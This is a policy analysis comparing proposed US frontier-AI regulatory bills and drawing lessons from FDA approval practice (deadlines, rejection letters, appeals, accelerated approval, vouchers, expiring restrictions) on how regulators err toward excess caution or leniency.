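By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI. None is law. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
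| Main restriction | The government can block dangerous models | Developers need approval before release | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| If officials can't decide | The model probably goes ahead | The model waits | The model probably goes ahead if it meets the standards |

All three would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which ordered the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Secretary serves at the president's pleasure, so the regulator would be far from independent by the European definition. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER proposals would have let the secretary appoint the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing centre, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Such officials would probably fail to act on some triggers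 under an administration that wants faster AI development, and they might act too readily against a particular company, but not others, if the administration were hostile to it.

Outside testers could be independent of the president but still depend on the companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* draws a comparison with credit-rating agencies, which lost public trust in 2008 because the companies they rated were paying them. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. But an evaluator who wants to be hired again has reason to please the developer, as the inspectors of English high-rises did before Grenfell. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditing and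 industry, and other ways of paying for audits.

The FRONTIER Act seems the most likely of the three to produce missed triggers. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so officials would have to explain why a particular model was too dangerous without citing a written rule. If they did nothing, they could say the verification organisation had not warned them clearly. The original version, which Trahan introduced with Republican Jay Obernolte in July, covered only developers with very large research budgets, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. That spares small firms the paperwork, but nearly every trigger would fall on a company able to fight it. The groups behind the September letter would complain about missed triggers if they could learn of them from the verification reports.

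Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It comes closest to the FDA's system and carries the greatest risk of over-caution. An official who was unsure about a model could keep it off the market by asking for another test, without declaring it dangerous. A large developer would protest and perhaps get a quick answer, but a small one might run out of money first. If an approved model turned out to be harmful, Congress would blame whoever approved it, as it did with drugs.

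Ball argues that Congress has not given the Commerce Department's export control bureau enough money for its work on AI chips, even though both parties support that work. If the new regulator were also short of money and staff, models would wait in a queue under the MONITOR Act, but under the FRONTIER Act they would probably go ahead before anyone had examined them properly.

The SAFE AI Act would most reduce errors caused by hidden development, because evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally. The evaluators would still depend on the companies' staff to explain complicated systems. Ball warns that this kind of daily contact can make officials defer to industry even without corruption. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, which would give them their own reason to hold back a doubtful model.

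Its timing could lead to arbitrary decisions. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months. A whole generation of models could be released and replaced in that time. If the standards arrive with the later measures, the secretary could stop a model before anyone had settled what counts as too dangerous.

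The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. A false trigger here would do far more harm than one against a single model, because it would delay everything the company built afterwards. The company would protest loudly, but its future users wouldn't know what they were missing. The critics' argument about the FDA therefore fits this part of the three bills best, although a missed trigger here could also do far more harm.

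### When would it trigger too often?

An independent body would probably trigger too often if developers had to wait for its permission, its mandate covered only danger, and its restrictions fell on small companies or on products that did not exist yet. It would probably also require minor safeguards such as filters too often, because few users would campaign against them. A single filter does little harm, but a body could add a great many over the years.

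An independent body would be more likely to trigger too rarely than too often if models could stay in use while it deliberated and the proposed restriction was to withdraw a rich company's popular model. A threshold body would usually face these conditions when dealing with a leading developer. Protection from dismissal would help its members resist the developer's complaints, but combining that protection with a safety-only mandate could turn a body that was too lenient into one that was too strict.

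At a ratio of 50, an over-cautious body does much less damage per mistake than a lenient one. If an over-cautious body has a 1% threshold and restricts a model with a 1.5% risk, the public loses about a quarter of a unit on average. If a lenient body has a 17% threshold and leaves alone a model with a 15% risk, the public loses more than 6.5 units on average. The over-cautious body could still do more harm in total if it restricted many low-risk models, or if each restriction did far more harm than the ratio implies.

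## How can an approval body be made answerable for refusals and delays?

Officials escape blame for a refusal or delay when nobody notices the losses it causes, so most remedies either make those losses easier to see or make it harder for officials to do nothing. No remedy covers every kind of loss, and each can cause new mistakes.

### What happens when a deadline passes

Deadlines target delay during a review. Reviews became much faster under PDUFA, though the FDA got extra staff at the same time. A deadline puts more pressure on officials if missing it has a consequence, and lawmakers can choose between several:

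| If officials miss the deadline | New mistake it invites |
| --- | --- |
| The product is approved automatically | Harmful products go on sale without a review |
| The application fails automatically | Officials can refuse a product by waiting, without giving a reason |
| Officials must explain the delay in public | Officials publish the same excuse every time |

If nobody has examined an application, the best guess at its risk is the average for similar applications. With the earlier figures of 100 units of harm and 25 of benefit, automatic approval is sensible only if fewer than 20% of such products are harmful. That might be true of replacement fire doors but is much less likely for new drugs. Automatic approval would also raise the average risk over time, because companies with weak products would gain most from applying to an overworked agency.

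A public explanation is safer, but it works only if somebody reads it and complains. Ministers intervened over long waits at England's Building Safety Regulator because developers and residents were already angry. Deadlines also don't shorten the years of trials before an application.

### Publishing rejection letters

When the FDA declines to approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why. The agency long treated these letters as confidential, so the public heard mainly the company's version. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* describes a 2015 analysis in which FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. The companies mentioned only 93 of the agency's 687 reasons, or about 14%.

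In July 2025 the FDA posted more than 200 letters online, all about drugs it had later approved. Most were already public, as Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy*. The agency made a bigger change that September, when it released 89 letters about products it had not approved, according to Jungman (2025) in *FDA releasing complete response letters for drugs and biologics*.

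The policy has been unstable since then. In April 2026 an unnamed drug company asked the FDA to warn companies before publishing a rejection letter and give them 10 days to object (BioSpace, *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA's trove of rejection letters*). The agency stopped releasing letters that month and confirmed the pause in July, then released 14 more within days. Liu (2026) reported another apparent pause in November (*FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*), but by December 2 the agency had posted two letters from November (Hobbs, 2026, *Watchdog Wednesday*).

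Publishing refusal letters lets outside experts check the FDA's reasoning, which should make a badly argued refusal harder to defend. But companies leave most of the agency's objections out of their own announcements, so the letters will often make a refusal look better justified. Publication may therefore protect officials from blame as often as it exposes them to it. The letters also don't cover drugs that companies abandoned before applying. There is no good evidence yet on whether publication has changed how often the FDA refuses good drugs.

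Officials who know that a letter will become public may list every conceivable deficiency to protect themselves. *Expert*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that a lawyer objects that publishing the letters breaks the FDA's own rules and may hinder its discussions with companies. The agency has planned a rule to clarify its powers. Removing trade secrets from each letter also takes staff time, which former commissioner Scott Gottlieb gave as the reason the FDA had not published the letters earlier.

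Europe has a more settled system. The European Medicines Agency usually publishes a report when it refuses a drug or a company withdraws an application. *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) describes proposals for the FDA to set a fixed publication deadline and write short, neutral summaries when it has to black out too much of a letter.

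### Appeal to a second panel

Appeals can correct wrongful refusals but not wrongful approvals, because companies appeal only against refusals. Suppose a panel reviews 50 beneficial drugs and 50 harmful ones, and judges 80% of each group correctly. It refuses 10 of the beneficial drugs and 40 of the harmful ones. If every refused company appeals to an equally accurate second panel, that panel approves 8 of the 10 beneficial drugs and 8 of the 40 harmful ones.

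At 25 units of benefit and 100 of harm per drug, those appeals bring the public 200 units of benefit and 800 of harm. If the stakes are reversed, as they might be for a fatal disease with no other treatments, the appeals bring 800 units of benefit and 200 of harm. A second panel can reduce the harm by treating the first refusal as evidence against the drug instead of starting afresh.

This example assumes that the panels make their mistakes independently. If both rely on the same misleading trial, an appeal will change fewer decisions, good or bad. A reversal can also be hard to interpret. For Replimune's melanoma drug, nobody will know until the larger trial ends whether the refusals or the approval was right.

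Appeals also favour companies that can pay for another round. Patients who would benefit from a drug usually can't appeal if its maker gives up, and nobody appeals on behalf of the people an approved drug will harm.

### Approval before the proof is complete

The FDA approved eteplirsen and aducanumab under its accelerated approval programme, which began in 1992 and covers drugs for serious illnesses. The programme allows approval based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit to patients. If a later confirmatory trial shows that benefit, the FDA grants full approval. If the trial fails, the agency can withdraw the approval, or the company can give it up.

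Accelerated approval shortens the testing before approval, where much of the hidden loss from delay occurs. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026), by ICER, an institute that assesses the value of medicines, cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each.

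The best figures on what happened afterwards are for cancer. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* followed 167 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA approved this way between 1992 and 2022:

| Status in August 2024 | Number of uses | Share | Median time from accelerated approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full approval | 102 | 61% | 3.1 years |
| Withdrawn | 31 | 19% | 3.8 years |
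| Unresolved | 34 | 20% | — |

If the medians are treated as averages, patients got in total about 316 years of earlier access to treatments that later won full approval (102 × 3.1) and about 118 years of access to treatments that did not (31 × 3.8). If the FDA would otherwise have waited for the confirmatory trials, the programme was worthwhile unless a year of selling a failed treatment does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a year of selling a confirmed one does good.

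That comparison makes the programme look somewhat better than it is, because it leaves out the 34 unresolved uses and because full approval does not always mean that a drug helps people live longer. Fierce Pharma's *'Most' cancer meds approved under FDA's accelerated pathway couldn't prove survival benefit* reports on a study that found no proven survival benefit for most of these drugs after five years.

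The main danger is that no one ever proves the drug works. Once a drug is on sale, its maker earns money whether or not the follow-up trial is finished, and patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might not get the drug. The 177 follow-up trials in one study, all required by the FDA between 2012 and 2021, took a median of 3.5 years to complete, according to HCPLive. More than half missed the agreed date, according to RAPS. Biogen ended its confirmatory trial of aducanumab early, with about 1,000 patients enrolled, so the trial could not show whether the drug worked.

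Failed trials do not always lead to withdrawal either. Among uses outside cancer that the FDA approved this way between 1992 and 2018, nine confirmatory trials failed to show a benefit, but only one use was withdrawn because of a failed trial. By the time a trial fails, the drug has patients who believe in it and will protest if officials take it away, as families did over Elevidys.

Congress responded in December 2022 by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and by simplifying withdrawal. Companies seem to have adapted quickly. Ten of 11 new drugs with accelerated approval in 2023 had a confirmatory trial under way or finished, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes*.

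Confirmation was already getting faster. *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval* (2025) found that the median time to full approval for cancer uses fell from 4.3 years for 1992–2013 to 2.3 years for 2014–2024, while the time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years to 3.2. Some of this improvement may not be real, because the slowest recent cases are still unresolved. *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* reports that 24 required studies were overdue at the start of 2026, seven of them by more than a year.

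The reform can cause wrongful refusals. In March 2024 the FDA turned down two applications for Regeneron's blood cancer drug odronextamab because the confirmatory trials had not progressed far enough. A large company can withstand that delay, but a small one may not be able to pay for a second trial before it has a product to sell.

### Priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced vouchers that would cut the review of selected drugs from 10–12 months to 1–2 months. To qualify, a product had to serve at least one of five national priorities, such as affordability or a large unmet medical need. Reviewers made a recommendation, a council discussed it with senior officials, and the relevant FDA centre then decided.

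*FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that the FDA awarded 22 vouchers and had approved 12 of the drugs by November 2026, several at least eight months sooner than usual. These approvals suggest that officials can finish some reviews much faster when their leaders want them to. They don't show that the FDA could safely review every drug this quickly, because officials picked the drugs and gave their makers extra attention. The agency had also lost a net 3,870 employees in the 2025 fiscal year, according to AgencyIQ's *Policy and promises* (2026), so other applicants may have waited longer, though nobody has published an estimate of how much longer.

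Critics accused the FDA of secretly choosing drugs for its fast-track review scheme and favouring companies that had met President Trump's demands on prices. Kuntz (2026), in *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative*, quotes the health policy professor Holly Fernandez Lynch calling the scheme "the worst of both worlds", because it risked political influence and many of the drugs might have qualified for other fast routes anyway. A company that depends on officials' goodwill for a quick review also has a reason not to criticise them.

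Makary had introduced the scheme by announcement rather than by formal rule, which made it easy to reverse, as Turow (2026) noted in *FDA Leadership Upheaval* soon after Makary resigned. In November Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved it. The health department says the pilot is continuing, but the FDA has awarded no vouchers since May.

### Putting numbers on both errors

An approval body could publish how heavily it weighs wrongly refusing a product against wrongly approving one. In Montazerhodjat and Lo's model, refusing an effective drug for pancreatic cancer does about 10 times as much harm as approving a useless one, while for prostate cancer the ratio is about 0.7. If the FDA announced such ratios in advance, patients and companies could argue about them before any particular drug was under review, and critics could check whether a refusal followed from them.

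Officials could still get the decision they wanted by misstating the risk. If the threshold is 20%, an official who is afraid to approve a product with a 15% risk could call it 25%. To discourage this, the body could record each estimate and later compare it with what happened. If officials approved 50 products and estimated a 20% risk for each, about 10 should turn out to be harmful. If the estimates were accurate, there would be only about a 5% chance of five or fewer being harmful, so a count that low would be evidence that officials had exaggerated the risks. A body that makes three decisions a year would need more than a decade to collect 50 cases.

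Officials could also have to estimate the benefits that patients lose by waiting. Suppose a drug has a 60% chance of saving 200 lives a year and a 40% chance of being useless, with side effects that kill 50 people a year. Another 18-month trial would settle the question. The options cost, on average:

- Waiting for the trial: 0.6 × 200 × 1.5 = 180 lives
- Approving the drug now and leaving it on sale for ten years: 0.4 × 50 × 10 = 200 lives
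- Approving it provisionally and withdrawing it after four years if it fails: 0.4 × 50 × 4 = 80 lives

Without the estimate, officials who ask for the trial would probably hear only about the deaths it prevents. The calculation also shows that provisional approval is best only if officials use their power to withdraw a drug.

Such estimates are easy to inflate, especially if they rely on the company's figures, and they can vary as widely as those for beta-blockers did. Officials should therefore publish the inputs as well as the total, and someone with no stake in the product should check them.

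### Auditing products nobody used

Later audits can't easily show whether officials refused too many good products, because a drug that never goes on sale has no patients to follow, and testing often stops too. Auditors can read the file, but then they are only repeating the officials' judgement with the same evidence.

Foreign approvals can supply some of the missing evidence. In November 2026 the FDA refused ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug from Summit Therapeutics that China had approved in May 2024. The drug had delayed the cancer's growth, but its effect on survival was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Gardner (2026), in *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug*, reported that the FDA would not overlook this. With longer follow-up, patients on the drug died at a rate about 24% lower than the comparison group, according to secwatch.observer's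 *FDA issues Complete Response Letter for Summit's ivonescimab BLA in EGFR-mutant NSCLC* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing. This later result is weaker evidence because Summit did the analysis after the planned one.

In a few years, auditors could examine how Chinese patients fared on ivonescimab. They would have to account for differences between the countries in patients and alternative treatments, and for how doctors chose who got the drug. Results from a country that approved a drug can also show that a refusal elsewhere was right, as when the experience of British patients revealed the dangers of practolol.

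Staged release would give cleaner evidence. After a refusal, the FDA could let a few randomly chosen hospitals offer the drug to willing patients, then compare their results with those of similar hospitals that did not offer it. This would make most sense for drugs that narrowly missed approval, where the case for refusal is weakest. It would still expose some patients to harmful drugs, and the maker might not want to pay for it.

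Many refused products will turn out to be good even if officials made no mistakes, so auditors should compare the share that turned out to be harmful with the risk threshold for refusal. If officials should refuse only products with at least a 20% risk of being harmful, then on average at least 8 of every 40 refused products should turn out to be harmful. A properly cautious body would have less than a 1% chance of a result of 2 or fewer. But products that another country has approved are probably better than the average refused product, so an audit based only on them would make officials look more cautious than they are.

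If auditors looked only at refusals, officials might approve doubtful products to avoid criticism. Auditors should therefore examine approvals too, and judge each decision by what officials knew when they made it.

### A restriction that expires

Several of these remedies could be combined for AI. A threshold body could restrict a new model for 30 days while allowing selected users, such as hospitals and cybersecurity teams, to use it. The restriction would then lapse unless the panel voted to renew it and published its reasons. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a review of similar length, with companies submitting models up to 30 days before release, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

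As before, missing a dangerous model costs the public 50 units, and restricting a harmless one for its useful life of 12 months costs 1. If selected users account for 40% of the model's benefit, the restriction costs only 0.6 units a year, or 0.05 a month. Suppose the panel thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. A month of tests would catch 90% of dangerous models and raise no false alarms. If the selected users themselves pose no danger, the expected losses are:

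| Decision | Expected loss |
| --- | --- |
| Release the model immediately | 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 |
| Restrict it for 12 months | 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 |
| Restrict it for a month and release it if the tests find nothing | 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.1 × 50 ≈ 0.30 |

If the tests find nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 0.5%. Keeping the restriction for the rest of the year would be worthwhile only if that chance were above about 1%, so the panel should let the restriction lapse. Extending it by a month would make sense if the panel had a new test that could catch half of the dangerous models the first tests missed. That would prevent about 0.13 units of harm, while the extra month of restriction would cause 0.05. A member's unease alone would not be a good reason to renew.

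The scheme could fail if the tests are unfinished on day 30. The risk would still be 5%, so releasing the model would have an expected loss of 2.5 units, compared with about 0.05 for another month of restriction. A developer could delay giving the panel access and wait for the restriction to lapse. The panel could stop the clock until the developer cooperates, but fearful officials could then stop it repeatedly by asking for more information. Someone outside the panel should decide whether a request justifies stopping the clock.

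Renewal could also become routine. A member who lets a restriction lapse could face an inquiry if the model then causes harm, while renewing it may only require copying last month's reasons. Lawmakers could require new evidence or a larger majority for each renewal, though a larger majority would let a few members force the release of a dangerous model. The body may also publish very little of its reasoning, because describing what the model can do could help attackers or foreign governments. A second panel with security clearance could read the full reasons.

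Giving access to selected users can reduce the pressure to lift a restriction, because the organisations most able to complain may be the first to get access. The more than 100 companies and agencies that the government allowed to use Mythos 5 again had less reason to object on behalf of everybody else. Officials could also reward their friends with access, as critics suspected with the drug vouchers. Published criteria, or a lottery among qualified applicants, would make such favouritism harder.

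The panel would learn much more from these users about how useful the model is than about how dangerous it is. A hospital that uses a model safely for a month reveals little about what a criminal would do with it. If the panel treated a month without incidents among trusted users as proof of safety, it could release a dangerous model with more confidence than before.
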